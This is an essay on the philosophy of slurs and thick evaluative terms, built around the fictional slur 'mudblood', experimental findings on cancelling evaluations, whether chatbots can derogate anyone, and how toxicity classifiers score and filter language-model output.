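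DiFranco and Morgan argue that slurring someone is wrong even when it has no effects. Jeshion's thought experiment makes this plausible, although she separates derogation from moral judgement. It also seems wrong for surgeons to mock a patient under anaesthetic, even if the patient never finds out and the surgeons treat everyone just as well afterwards. A consequentialist could reply that we are really condemning a habit that usually does harm. That would explain why we think badly of the surgeons, but not why they seem to have wronged this patient.

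If the Articulation Account is right about offence, an editor could make a sentence less offensive by changing the form of a word without changing the proposition. *Inflammatory Language* allows that a slur may be synonymous with its neutral counterpart. In that case, replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" would preserve everything the sentence means, although on Nunberg's account it would hide whose side the speaker had taken.

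A slur might still derogate when its spelling changes. If Draco sends Hermione a letter that says "You mudbl\*\*d", the asterisks may make the word less unpleasant to look at, but he has still derogated her. And if Draco's friends started writing "mudbl\*\*d", that spelling would probably acquire the same associations as the original.

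## Thick terms such as "cruel", and whether their evaluation can be taken away

An editor can take the insult out of "Hermione is a mudblood" by writing "muggle-born", but it is harder to take the condemnation out of "Filch was cruel to the first-years" and still report what Filch, the school caretaker, did. "Filch hurt the first-years" is too broad, because a doctor who puts a needle into a patient's spine hurts the patient without being cruel. "Filch enjoyed hurting the first-years" is too narrow, because people can be cruel without enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* takes some examples from the philosopher Margaret Little: kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, and forgetting to ask a friend to a party. All of these can be cruel, but it is hard to say what they have in common without using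 "cruel".

English may lack a neutral word for cruelty only by accident, as it lacks an everyday word for the back of the knee. Or such a word may be impossible, because cruel acts have nothing in common except that they are bad in a certain way. Separabilists think the meaning of a thick term has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, even if nobody can state them exactly. Inseparabilists think it has no such parts. Even if separabilists are right, an editor may not be able to delete the evaluative part and keep a useful description.

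### The disentangling argument

From the 1950s on, R. M. Hare held that a thick term has a descriptive meaning, which settles what the word applies to, and an evaluation, which adds only praise or criticism. John McDowell argued against this view in 1981, and Bernard Williams took up the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* presents it using "chaste", which praises a kind of sexual restraint. Imagine an outsider who has no idea why anyone would value such restraint:

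1. If "chaste" combined a separate approval with a description that fits all and only the chaste things, the outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases.
2. The outsider couldn't do this without grasping why insiders approve of chastity.
3. Therefore, "chaste" doesn't combine a separate approval with a description of that kind.

To see the appeal of step 2, suppose the outsider has a long list of people whom the insiders call chaste. The outsider must decide whether the word also applies to a widow who remarries within a month, and to a monk who writes love poems but never sends them. The insiders may disagree about these cases too, but they know to argue about what sexual restraint is good for, while the outsider has only the list. Williams thought an anthropologist could learn the word without sharing the insiders' values, but only by managing to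 "grasp imaginatively" the point of using it.

Hare rejected step 2. He thought an outsider could notice that a new case resembles the old ones and apply the word on that basis. He also thought speakers can already isolate the description by putting "chaste" in scare quotes or saying it in a certain tone. Scare quotes help only people who already understand the word, so they don't show that an outsider could learn the description independently, though they don't rule it out.

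### Shapelessness

Hare's outsider needs similarities that a person can recognise without understanding the insiders' values. Many of McDowell's supporters deny that there are any. They claim that only evaluative similarities unite the things a thick term applies to, a view philosophers call shapelessness.

Defenders of shapelessness think that cruel acts have no non-evaluative feature in common. This is stronger than the claim that no description is part of the meaning of "cruel". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all water is H2O, even though being H2O isn't part of the meaning of "water". If all cruel acts similarly shared some undiscovered non-evaluative feature, an outsider could look for it and use it to predict what insiders would call cruel.

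Their main evidence is the variety of things that fall under a single thick term. It can be kind to shovel a neighbour's snow, adopt a stray cat, stand up to someone's bully, tell the truth or tell a white lie. A list of such acts wouldn't tell an outsider which other acts are kind. One reply is that all these acts benefit a person or animal for their own sake, and that we can describe a benefit without evaluating anything, as an increase in happiness. This description is probably too broad. A parent who gives a child nothing but sweets may make the child happier for the child's own sake, but it is doubtful that this is kind.

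The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen has a better reply, which is that our failure to say what cruel acts have in common without using "cruel" doesn't show that the word is evaluative. It may show only that some words have no paraphrase. We may also be unable to say what every instance of pain has in common, across all the animals that feel it, without using "pain", yet "pain" seems to be a descriptive word.

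### The missing premise

If the disentangling argument succeeds, no independent description picks out exactly the chaste things. Inseparabilists often conclude that "chaste" has no separate descriptive and evaluative parts. But this follows only if they also assume that, were the parts separate, the descriptive part alone would determine what the word applies to.

The phrase "good knife" shows why this assumption is doubtful. "Good" and "knife" are plainly separate, but someone who understood only "knife" couldn't pick out the good knives, because the evaluation helps determine what the phrase applies to. If the approval in "chaste" does the same, then a separabilist can agree that the outsider would fail to pick out what is chaste.

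An inseparabilist could think that the meaning of "chaste" has no parts but that some description happens to fit exactly the same things. This view would be unusual, but the disentangling argument would count against it too, since an outsider could learn the description. The argument is therefore directly about whether a matching description exists, not whether meanings have parts.

### How separabilists use the evaluation

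Simon Blackburn, a separabilist, calls this answer "evaluation drives extension". He also argues that critics of a thick term need to be able to separate its description from its attitude. He thinks people who call adult women "cute" are responding with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticise them, we have to be able to identify that appearance and say it doesn't deserve the admiration. But an inseparabilist can say nearly the same thing. "Cute" could imply something about an unthreatening appearance without being a combination of that description and an attitude, and a critic could still deny that such an appearance merits admiration.

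Stephan Burton suggests that "selfish" means roughly *bad in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first*. Taking the last seat in a lifeboat, for example, may be selfish if seven children could have squeezed into it, but not if the only other candidate was another adult. So an outsider who can tell when people put themselves first still can't tell when they are selfish. If we can distinguish the bad instances only by asking which ones are selfish, Burton's definition is circular.

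Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) address this problem by leaving part of the description blank. On their analysis, a distribution x is just if and only if:

- x is good;
- there are some properties, which the meaning of "just" doesn't specify, that distributions have as distributions;
- x has these properties; and
- these properties make any distribution that has them good.

Suppose one person thinks that equal shares make a distribution good, and another thinks that shares should match effort. They will apply the word "just" to different distributions but mean the same thing by it. To predict which distributions either of them will call just, an outsider has to know what that person thinks makes a distribution good, as well as that the word applies to distributions.

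Elstein and Hurka analyse many virtues and vices slightly differently. On their account, an act is courageous if it is good, the agent accepts harm or a risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and any act with this feature is good because of it. This description contains a second evaluation, because we have to judge which aims are good and how good they are. That explains why running into a burning house to save a child is courageous, while doing so to save a hat is foolhardy.

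These analyses are only sketches, but they answer the disentangling argument by separating the description from the evaluation. They are much less useful to an editor, because the description is too thin to use without the evaluation. Deleting the evaluative clauses from the analysis of "just" leaves only that x is a distribution with some properties or other, which is true of every distribution. Deleting them from the analysis of "courageous" leaves only that someone accepted a risk for some purpose, which is equally true of the person who saved the hat.

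### Brutality as a way of being bad

Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas (2013) defend inseparability by comparing thick terms to colour words. We can define a bachelor as a man who is unmarried, but we can't define red as a colour with some further feature, because the only feature that distinguishes red from other colours is redness. Red is a specific way of being coloured, or in philosophers' terms, a determinate of the determinable *coloured*. Harcourt and Thomas think being brutal is similarly a specific way of being bad.

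This model explains how "brutal" can both evaluate and inform. Calling an act brutal implies that it is bad, just as calling a car red implies that it is coloured, and in each case the more specific word gives more information. The model would also explain why nobody can find the neutral counterpart of "brutal", since taking the badness out of brutality would be like taking the colour out of red.

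The comparison with colours fails in some places, however. Nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal. Harcourt and Thomas could perhaps switch from colours to tastes, since a sauce can be both sweet and sour. A more serious objection is that a red thing is always coloured, whereas rudeness isn't always bad. Interrupting a swindler who is about to get an old man's signature may be both rude and the right thing to do. Harcourt and Thomas can reply that the interruption is still bad in one respect, but that the good it does outweighs this. This reply is convincing for cruelty, since even justified cruelty seems to leave something to regret, but less so for rudeness to a swindler.

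### The case of "lewd"

The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen thinks both sides are wrong about where the evaluation comes from. In his 2013 book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, he argues that "lewd" describes overt sexual display and that its truth-conditional content doesn't include the claim that such display is bad. Someone who calls a show lewd is mainly saying what kind of show it is, and conveys disapproval as background. Listeners infer the disapproval because it is common knowledge that people who use the word mostly disapprove of such display.

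Väyrynen's evidence comes from words whose associated values some speakers reject. In *Thickness and Evaluation*, Eklund (2014) divides this evidence into two arguments. The first is about projection. People who see nothing wrong with sexual display avoid saying "The show is lewd", but they also avoid "The show isn't lewd", "Is the show lewd?" and "If the show is lewd, the newspapers will complain." If badness were part of the meaning of "lewd", these people should be happy to say that the show isn't lewd.

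The second argument is that speakers can set the evaluation aside. Someone can say, "Whether or not the show is lewd, there's nothing bad about its being explicit." By contrast, "Whether or not Tom is a bachelor, he's married" is odd, because being married settles that Tom isn't a bachelor. Eklund gives the example of someone who enjoys a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd, and hopes that it will be next year. This speaker seems to use "lewd" literally and without criticism.

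Familiar kinds of indirect meaning only partly fit these observations. Conversational implicatures usually disappear under negation, so they don't explain why people avoid "isn't lewd". Conventional implicatures survive negation, but speakers can't easily set them aside, so it sounds odd to say, "Whether or not it's surprising that a tall man is agile, Shaq is tall but agile." Väyrynen therefore proposes a background implication that arises from how people usually use the word.

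Brent Kyle explains the projection differently. Saying that Isolde "isn't chaste" suggests that she is unchaste, much as "isn't happy" suggests "unhappy". Asking whether she is chaste suggests that she might be. Someone who rejects the whole idea of chastity will want to avoid both suggestions, even if being good in some way is part of what "chaste" means. Kyle's explanation needs two mechanisms where Väyrynen's needs one, but both of Kyle's mechanisms are independently plausible.

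I think Eklund has a stronger objection. Someone might think that the notion of goodness belongs to a corrupt ideology and should be replaced. They would refuse to say that giving to charity is good, to say that it isn't, or to ask whether it is. Väyrynen's reasoning would then imply that "good" isn't evaluative in meaning either, which is hard to believe. Eklund suggests that "good" evaluates things as a matter of meaning, and that anyone who uses it also conveys approval of evaluating things in that way. The objector avoids the word so as not to convey that approval. The same could be true of people who refuse to use "lewd".

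This reply doesn't explain the carnival case. For such cases, Eklund proposes that a principle such as "lewd things are bad" can be part of what gives a word its meaning, even though competent speakers may reject it. That is possible, but it weakens the link between meaning and commitment that made it attractive to put the evaluation in the meaning.

Eklund also points out that Väyrynen's arguments are about words, while the disentangling argument is partly about how people come to classify things. We can use the name "Bob" after overhearing it, without having met Bob. Similarly, an outsider might use "lewd" correctly only because people who shared the outlook had picked out the property it stands for. If so, "lewd" could be descriptive in meaning even though nobody would have had the word without the values.

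If Väyrynen is right about "cruel", the editor doesn't need to find a neutral word to replace it, and there may not be one. The editor can keep "cruel" and make it clear that no criticism is intended.

### Thick terms and slurs

Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic (2016) extend the presuppositional account of slurs to thick terms. On their account, "lewd" presupposes, roughly, that sexually explicit things are bad because they are sexually explicit. This would explain why the disapproval, like a slur's offence, remains in denials and questions.

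Thick terms and slurs behave differently in other settings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The table applies its comparisons to "mudblood".

| Setting | "Lewd" | "Mudblood" |
|---|---|---|
| Denial or question | The disapproval survives. | The offence survives, though less of it in denials. |
| "Pam said that…", followed by the speaker's disagreement | The disapproval is Pam's alone. | Some of the offence stays with the speaker. |
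| Quotation | The word causes little discomfort. | The word may still offend. |
| "Whether or not it's a bad thing, we can neutrally describe this as…" | Some people find this acceptable. | This sounds much worse. |
| Replacement with a neutral word | No everyday word fits exactly. | "Muggle-born" seems to fit. |

A slur is therefore easier to replace than a thick term, but harder to use neutrally. Cepollaro and Stojanovic could keep their single explanation for both kinds of word and attribute the extra offence of slurs to something else, such as a taboo. Väyrynen thinks a theory can treat the two differently without that counting against it.

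A person who uses a slur often means the derogation to be the main point, and everyone present may already know the target's group. This fits badly with the idea that speakers take the derogation for granted.

Hare relied on the analogy in a dispute with Philippa Foot, who argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing disrespect must accept that it is rude. If so, a description can entail an evaluation. Hare replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who accepts that Hermione is muggle-born would have to call her a mudblood and despise her. People avoid this by using the neutral word, and Hare thought we could do the same with "rude" if we had a neutral word for it.

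Foot could reply that refusing to use a word doesn't change whether it applies. A person who dislikes the word "prune" can insist on "dried plum", but the thing in the bowl is still a prune. On Jeshion's view of slurs, "Hermione is a mudblood" is likewise true even if we refuse to say it, but its truth doesn't commit anyone to contempt. To defeat Hare, Foot has to show that "rude" differs from slurs in that its condemnation is part of the proposition.

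### Experiments on cancelling the evaluation

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own judgement about whether someone can call an act cruel without criticising it. For *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) instead recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round on what a contradiction is. Each participant read sentences in which a speaker conveyed something and then took it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy," and rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

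The experiment used six negative thick terms, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "honest" and "generous". Some participants read about a person's behaviour and others about a person's character. For comparison, other groups read sentences that took back an entailment (that a couch is a piece of furniture) or a conversational implicature (that someone who ate some of the cookies didn't eat all of them).

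| What the speaker takes back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| An entailment | 7.33 |
| The criticism in a negative thick term (behaviour) | 7.29 |
| The criticism in a negative thick term (character) | 7.21 |
| The praise in a positive thick term (character) | 6.22 |
| The praise in a positive thick term (behaviour) | 5.98 |
| An implicature that arises in most contexts | 3.04 |
| An implicature that depends on the particular context | 2.70 |

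The ratings for thick terms were much closer to those for entailments than to those for implicatures. Participants found it about as contradictory to take back the criticism in "cruel" (8.05 for behaviour) as to deny that a couch is furniture (8.07). This is strong evidence that the evaluation isn't an ordinary conversational implicature.

Willemsen and Reuter's result is weaker evidence that the evaluation is part of the proposition, because presuppositions and conventional implicatures are hard to cancel too. It also does not address Väyrynen's best evidence. He accepts that it is odd to call an act cruel and then deny that it is bad in any way, but his argument depends on words such as "lewd" and "chaste". Willemsen and Reuter left out terms connected with sexual morality or religion because not everyone shares the evaluations those terms convey.

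In a commentary on Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Cepollaro observes that such results are compatible both with the view that the evaluation is part of the proposition and with the view that it is only a pragmatic implication. On the first view, participants may have made sense of some of the sentences by reading the thick term non-literally, since English has no neutral word the speaker could use instead. On the second, the implication may be so routine that people struggle to ignore it.

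Willemsen also describes an experiment run with Judith Martens in which a speaker called what Jim had done cruel and added that this didn't mean he should have acted differently. Participants found this even less contradictory than taking back a conversational implicature. They apparently treat the criticism in "cruel" as hard to remove, but not the implication that Jim should have acted differently. This is surprising if, as Williams thought, thick terms typically give people reasons to act.

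### Is praise easier to remove than criticism?

Willemsen and Reuter (2020) first found the difference between positive and negative terms in a smaller experiment with 205 participants, reported in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*. The mean ratings were 7.17 for negative terms and 5.81 for positive ones, a difference that no theory of thick terms had predicted. The negative words do not seem to have been stronger, since 399 other people rated the positive ones as more intense. The difference may instead arise because people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being cruel to just the right degree. However, the 2021 experiment found the same difference for character, and it is harder to see why an honest character would be bad.

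Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found that the difference also holds for "good" and "bad". If "good" does little except evaluate, then calling an act good while adding that you are saying nothing positive about it should be as contradictory as a sentence can be, and just as contradictory as the corresponding sentence with "bad". The ratings must therefore partly reflect something other than what the words mean, which should make us cautious about the whole method.

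Social expectations may be part of the answer. In an experiment reported in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), 700 people each read one sentence in which the speaker claimed to be using a word "in a fully neutral way", and rated how contradictory it was. For positive thick terms, the mean rating was 4.90, but few people chose a number near the middle. Most often they chose 1 or 9, so they seem to have understood the sentence in two different ways. Ratings for negative thick terms were clearly above the midpoint.

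Willemsen and colleagues think that people sometimes use positive terms to say only that someone has met a minimum standard. If a cashier gives a customer the right change, "That was honest" may be true without being praise. Cruelty has no such minimum, because nobody expects people to be at least a little cruel. In a further experiment with short stories, participants took a positive term to express little or no praise when the behaviour only met expectations, and a lot of praise when it exceeded them. This supports the explanation, but meeting an expectation is arguably still good, so the speaker may be removing only the praise and still evaluating the behaviour positively.

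More recent evidence makes the difference between positive and negative thick terms less certain. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) included thick terms from outside ethics, examining words such as "courageous", "smart" and "tasty" in English, Dutch and Italian through cancellation, sentence completion and word association. It found no reliable difference between the positive and negative terms. It also found none between moral, intellectual and aesthetic terms, which counts against explaining the conflict with earlier findings by the wider range of words, even though expectations of decency have little to do with whether food is tasty.

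The same study did find that thick terms behave differently from descriptive words that are equally pleasant or unpleasant. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from large collections of text. It used the modifiers "truly" and "really", which often emphasise an evaluation, to distinguish thick terms like "courageous" from descriptive words like "narrow" and words with merely pleasant associations, like "sunny". So there is fairly good evidence that the evaluation in "cruel" is more than an unpleasant association, but it is still unclear whether the praise in "honest" is any easier to remove.

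## What each view predicts for changing a text or a model

Philosophers developed these views of slurs and thick terms to explain human speech, not to guide software. The predictions below extend the views to editing tools, and their defenders might reject some of them. Suppose an engineer wants a tool that makes a text harmless but keeps its information, and tries it on five sentences:

- **Slur used:** Hermione is a mudblood.
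- **Slur negated:** Hermione is not a mudblood.
- **Slur quoted:** "Mudblood" is a slur.
- **Polite insult:** Muggle-borns are inferior to other wizards.
- **Thick term:** That was a cruel decision.

In the table, "in the proposition" stands for Hom and May's view, "second layer" for views like Potts's and Jeshion's, and "outside meaning" for the Articulation Account. The rows for "cruel" use the views about thick terms instead.

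| Sentence | Where the insult or evaluation is | What a tool would have to remove | What it could keep | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used | In the proposition | The claim that Hermione deserves condemnation for being muggle-born | The fact that she is muggle-born | Most of what the speaker claimed |
| Slur used | Second layer | The contempt | The whole proposition | Evidence of the speaker's attitude |
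| Slur used | Outside meaning | The usual spelling | The whole meaning, and even the word | The exact wording |
| Slur negated | In the proposition | The suggestion that some people are mudbloods | The denial, but only in a paraphrase | The truth of the sentence, if the tool writes "muggle-born" |
| Slur negated | Second layer | The contempt | The denial that she is muggle-born | Evidence of the speaker's attitude |
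| Slur negated | Outside meaning | The usual spelling | The whole meaning, and even the word | The exact wording |
| Slur quoted | In the proposition, or second layer | Nothing, because quoting the word derogates no one | Everything | Nothing, unless the tool replaces the word and makes the sentence false |
| Slur quoted | Outside meaning | The usual spelling | The statement about the word | The exact spelling |
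| Polite insult | In the proposition, on every view | The claim itself | The topic | The whole proposition |
| Thick term | In the meaning, as a separate part | The part that condemns | A very thin description | Most of what distinguishes cruel decisions from others |
| Thick term | In the meaning, but not as a separate part | The word "cruel" | A rough substitute, such as "The decision hurt people" | The information that the decision was cruel |
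| Thick term | Outside the meaning, as an implication | The implied disapproval | The word "cruel", with a disclaimer | The speaker's disapproval |

### Where each kind of edit should fail

If the Articulation Account is right, a filter that masks "mudblood" removes the offence, because it removes the spelling that triggers the associations. But it leaves the insult, since Draco can still derogate Hermione with "mudbl\*\*d" or a code word, or by saying politely that muggle-borns are inferior. The filter also masks the word when a teacher is explaining that it is a slur.

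To test this prediction, researchers would have to measure offence and derogation separately. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of automated moderation and reclaimed slurs, shows how they might do this. Its annotators each labelled 100 tweets containing a slur. They judged whether the use was derogatory, with a reminder that this doesn't mean the same as "offensive" or "harmful", and separately whether they would want a moderation model to report the tweet as hate speech. If researchers showed people the same tweets with and without the slur masked, the masked versions should get lower ratings for offence but about the same ratings for derogation.

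Antony, who thinks people react to the word they recognise, would expect masking to help only when it makes the slur harder to recognise. Researchers could compare the usual spelling with an unfamiliar one that readers recognise just as easily. If both offend equally, that would count against the Articulation Account.

Results would also depend on how the researchers define "derogatory". The instructions in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* allow mock impoliteness, such as friends insulting each other in fun, to count as derogatory. Jeshion wouldn't count it unless the friends had contempt for each other's group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, is closer to Jeshion's view. One of its prompts defines "derogatory" as expressing a low opinion, with a note that the term concerns the producer of the content. However, another prompt makes the model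 label every use of a slur either "reclaimed" or "derogatory", and neither label fits the teacher's explanation.

If derogation is a second layer of meaning, a tool that replaces "mudblood" with "muggle-born" keeps the facts but hides the speaker's attitude. People who read the edited version of Draco's letters should be as good as readers of the original at saying whose parents aren't wizards, but worse at saying what Draco thinks of those people. If they did as well as readers of the original on both questions, his contempt must be clear from the rest of the letters, and the replacement would hide little of it in practice.

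Hom and May's account implies that these readers would also be wrong about what Draco claimed. Researchers could test the two accounts by asking people whether "No mudbloods enrolled this year" is true when fifty muggle-borns have enrolled. A "yes" would support Hom and May, and a "no" would support the second-layer view unless people were answering as if the bigots' story were true.

On any of these views, the tool should fail when someone objects to the word itself. It would turn "Hermione isn't a mudblood, she's muggle-born" into "Hermione isn't muggle-born, she's muggle-born." Such objections may be common, judging by the continuations that Carrus and Panzeri collected.

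If the evaluation in "cruel" is inseparable from the description, any neutral version changes the description too. To test this, researchers could describe several decisions by a headmaster, some cruel and others only strict or careless. One group would read a sentence calling one of them "a cruel decision", and another would read the tool's neutral version of that sentence. Both groups would then guess which decision it was about. If the second group guessed just as well, inseparabilists would have to explain how. If it did worse, separabilists could still be right, because on Elstein and Hurka's analysis the descriptive part is also too unspecific to identify cruel decisions by itself.

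Väyrynen's view suggests keeping "cruel" and adding a disclaimer. Judging by how Willemsen and Reuter's participants rated such sentences, this would probably make the text sound incoherent.

### From the meaning of a word to the inside of a model

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues that spelling out the meaning of words like "generous" for a machine requires assuming that their description and evaluation can be disentangled. This is plausible for a programmer who writes definitions, but a language model learns the word from examples. A model's success with "generous" also doesn't show that the description can be learned without the evaluation. The outsider in the disentangling argument doesn't understand why insiders value what they praise, but a model's training text is full of insiders explaining why.

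Engineers often look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a feature such as contempt. If they find separate directions for contempt and for being muggle-born, they have learned something about one network. That doesn't settle whether the English word "mudblood" combines the two, as a philosopher might claim, and the philosopher's claim doesn't settle whether a network represents them separately.

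Two features can be separate in meaning but overlap in a network. Calling a sentence ungrammatical doesn't imply that its writer is immoral. Yet *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that the directions for moral and grammatical goodness had a correlation of 0.58 in an OpenAI embedding model, which converts a text into a single list of numbers. The moral direction, for example, was the difference between the numbers for phrases such as "morally virtuous" and phrases such as "morally wrong". Some of the overlap may reflect general approval, since both directions run from bad to good.

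If the directions for moral and grammatical goodness overlap, deleting one can change a text's score on the other. Let h be the list of numbers for a text, and let u and v be the moral and grammatical directions, each of length 1. The text's scores are h·u and h·v, where the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. To delete moral goodness, an engineer replaces h with h − (h·u)u. The moral score becomes zero, and the grammatical score changes from h·v to h·v − (h·u)(u·v). If the overlap u·v is 0.58 and the moral score was 10, the grammatical score falls by 5.8. It stays the same only if the overlap or the original moral score is zero.

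An edit can also work when the meaning has no separable parts. A drawing program stores red as separate numbers for hue, saturation and lightness, and setting the saturation to zero produces grey, but this doesn't show that the meaning of "red" has a colourless part. Similarly, an engineer might subtract a "bad" direction from a model's activations for "cruel" and get a usable list of numbers, even if Harcourt and Thomas are right that being cruel is simply one way of being bad.

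To apply the philosophers' views to activations, we must also assume that the features inside a model match the parts of a word's meaning closely enough that changing one feature changes only one part.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this assumption some support. It found that models separate moral concepts in much the way people do when they label text. But those concepts are different moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, so the finding doesn't show that a model separates the description from the condemnation within a single word. Categories can also be easy to tell apart even when their directions overlap.

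Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training could produce such separations. A model may start with similar representations for "racket" the noise and "racket" the sports equipment. Training makes them less similar, because words like "din" tend to appear near the noise sense and words like "tennis" near the sports sense.

If this explanation extends to slurs, the assumption is more plausible for "mudblood" than for "cruel". Training text contains "muggle-born" without contempt, and contempt without muggle-borns, so a model can learn to represent each independently. But training text contains few descriptions of cruelty that don't condemn it. How well a model separates two features may therefore depend more on whether they occur separately in its training text than on how meaning works. Researchers could test this by training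 one small model on text that includes a slur's neutral counterpart and another on text without it.

Even a clean separation wouldn't show that contempt is a second layer of meaning. "Mudblood" and "muggle-born" appear near different words, and would do so whether they differed in meaning, in who says them or in how people react to their spelling. A model that predicts text well would have to represent the difference in all three cases.

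### Whether a model can derogate anyone

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise the school's admissions, and it writes, "Hermione is a mudblood." If the chatbot has no contempt for muggle-borns, replacing the slur doesn't hide anyone's attitude. But then it is unclear whether the original sentence derogated Hermione.

The sentence could be insulting even if the chatbot has no mind. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's words get their ordinary meanings from the words' history and the conventions of the language, as do the words in human slips. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats", has still said something false. This view and Hom and May's account together imply that the chatbot's sentence ascribes an insulting property to Hermione. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself asserts anything.

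Their main example is a conversation in which ChatGPT called a writer's essay "stunning" without having retrieved it. "Stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own judgement, but ChatGPT had no judgement to express. Similarly, "That was a cruel decision" might be a condemnation when a chatbot writes it, even though the chatbot doesn't disapprove of anything.

If derogating someone means expressing contempt for them, as Jeshion thinks, a chatbot without contempt can produce a slur but can't derogate anyone with it. Aytekin (2025) similarly argues in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* that language models can't insult anyone, because they lack the intention, understanding and consciousness that an insult requires. Part of the argument is that a model feels no anger or disdain. This wouldn't persuade Jeshion, who thinks contempt has no characteristic feeling. She would have to ask whether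 the chatbot regards muggle-borns as lesser.

The chatbot's treatment of muggle-borns when no slur is involved would also be relevant. If it gave their essays lower marks than identical essays by other students, it would at least behave somewhat like a person with contempt. The slur would look more like a slip if the chatbot used it once and otherwise treated muggle-borns like everyone else.

The conclusion is different if a slur expresses contempt by convention, whether or not the speaker feels any. A railway station's automatic apology for a delay expresses regret, although the loudspeaker has none. We would probably attribute the regret to the railway company, whose staff wrote the announcement. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, the designers of a chatbot don't decide the form and content of its sentences in this way, so there may be nobody to attribute the contempt to. The same question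 arises for Marques, who argues in *Does hate speech express hate?* that hate speech is prejudicial because it expresses hatred, and not only because it may do harm.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the meaning of an AI system's output to how people understand it. The paper counts the system's use of a slur as a demeaning act, but denies that the system has intentions. This lets researchers classify outputs without first settling questions about the model's intentions. It also implies that a slur in a computer-generated file that nobody reads demeans no one. That implication seems reasonable for a chatbot's output, but less so for a slur that a bigot writes in a private diary.

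Corvi and colleagues also discuss Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that AI systems shouldn't produce expressives, which are speech acts that express a psychological state, because these systems have no psychology. If using a slur is partly an expressive act, as Frigerio and Tenchini think, this rule would exclude slurs. But it would also exclude "I'm delighted to help", so it doesn't explain what is especially bad about slurs.

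The case is simpler when a person uses the model's words. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current language models can't make assertions, even after developers fine-tune them for accuracy, because the people they interact with can't sanction them. The models can, however, produce assertions on behalf of people. If Draco asks a chatbot for a letter that calls Hermione a mudblood and then sends it, Draco derogates her. Aytekin likewise holds that the user is responsible for an insult made through an AI system.

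This doesn't help when nobody asked for the slur. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating chatbots as proxies can't explain who is responsible for everything they produce, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. We would then have to either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our idea of responsibility.

In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich consider whole systems instead of single sentences. They argue that AI romance systems subordinate women by communicating an unjust perspective on relationships, even if a chatbot's output isn't generally speech. Similarly, a company that knew its chatbot called people mudbloods and kept selling it might communicate that this is an acceptable way to treat muggle-borns. The argument is less convincing for a single slur that even the company didn't expect.

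Hermione could reasonably be offended in any of these cases. Aytekin argues that people can rightly take offence at what a model's slur represents, including failures of data and design, even though the model insulted no one.

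## Scoring and suppressing toxic language

Engineers who want a model to write less harmful text need a measure they can apply to millions of sentences. Most have used a toxicity classifier, a program that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Its developers call a comment toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people may well leave the conversation. This defines toxicity by offence rather than derogation. Draco and a friend who enjoy calling people mudbloods are derogating them, but neither is offended or leaves the conversation.

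### How a classifier learns to score

Engineers train a classifier on online comments that people have already labelled. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one to predict the fraction of annotators who had called each comment toxic. If y is that fraction and p is the classifier's score, training reduces

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals y. So if three out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the ideal score is 0.3. A higher score means that more people would object, not that the comment is more vicious. The classifier receives only the text, with no information about who wrote it or why the annotators objected.

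To measure a language model, researchers usually give it the beginnings of sentences, called prompts, and score 25 continuations of each. They then report two numbers:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and three continuations of each:

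| Prompt | Scores | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.5, and the toxicity probability is 1/3. Only one of the nine continuations is toxic, so both numbers measure the model's worst behaviour rather than what a typical reader would see. Both would tend to rise if the model wrote more continuations of each prompt.

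### Suppressing text with high scores

The simplest way to use the score is as a filter. Welbl and colleagues removed high-scoring documents from a model's training text. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents and reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.17. They also filtered the model's output. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a program kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This alone reduced the probability to 0.05, and the two filters together reduced it to 0.01.

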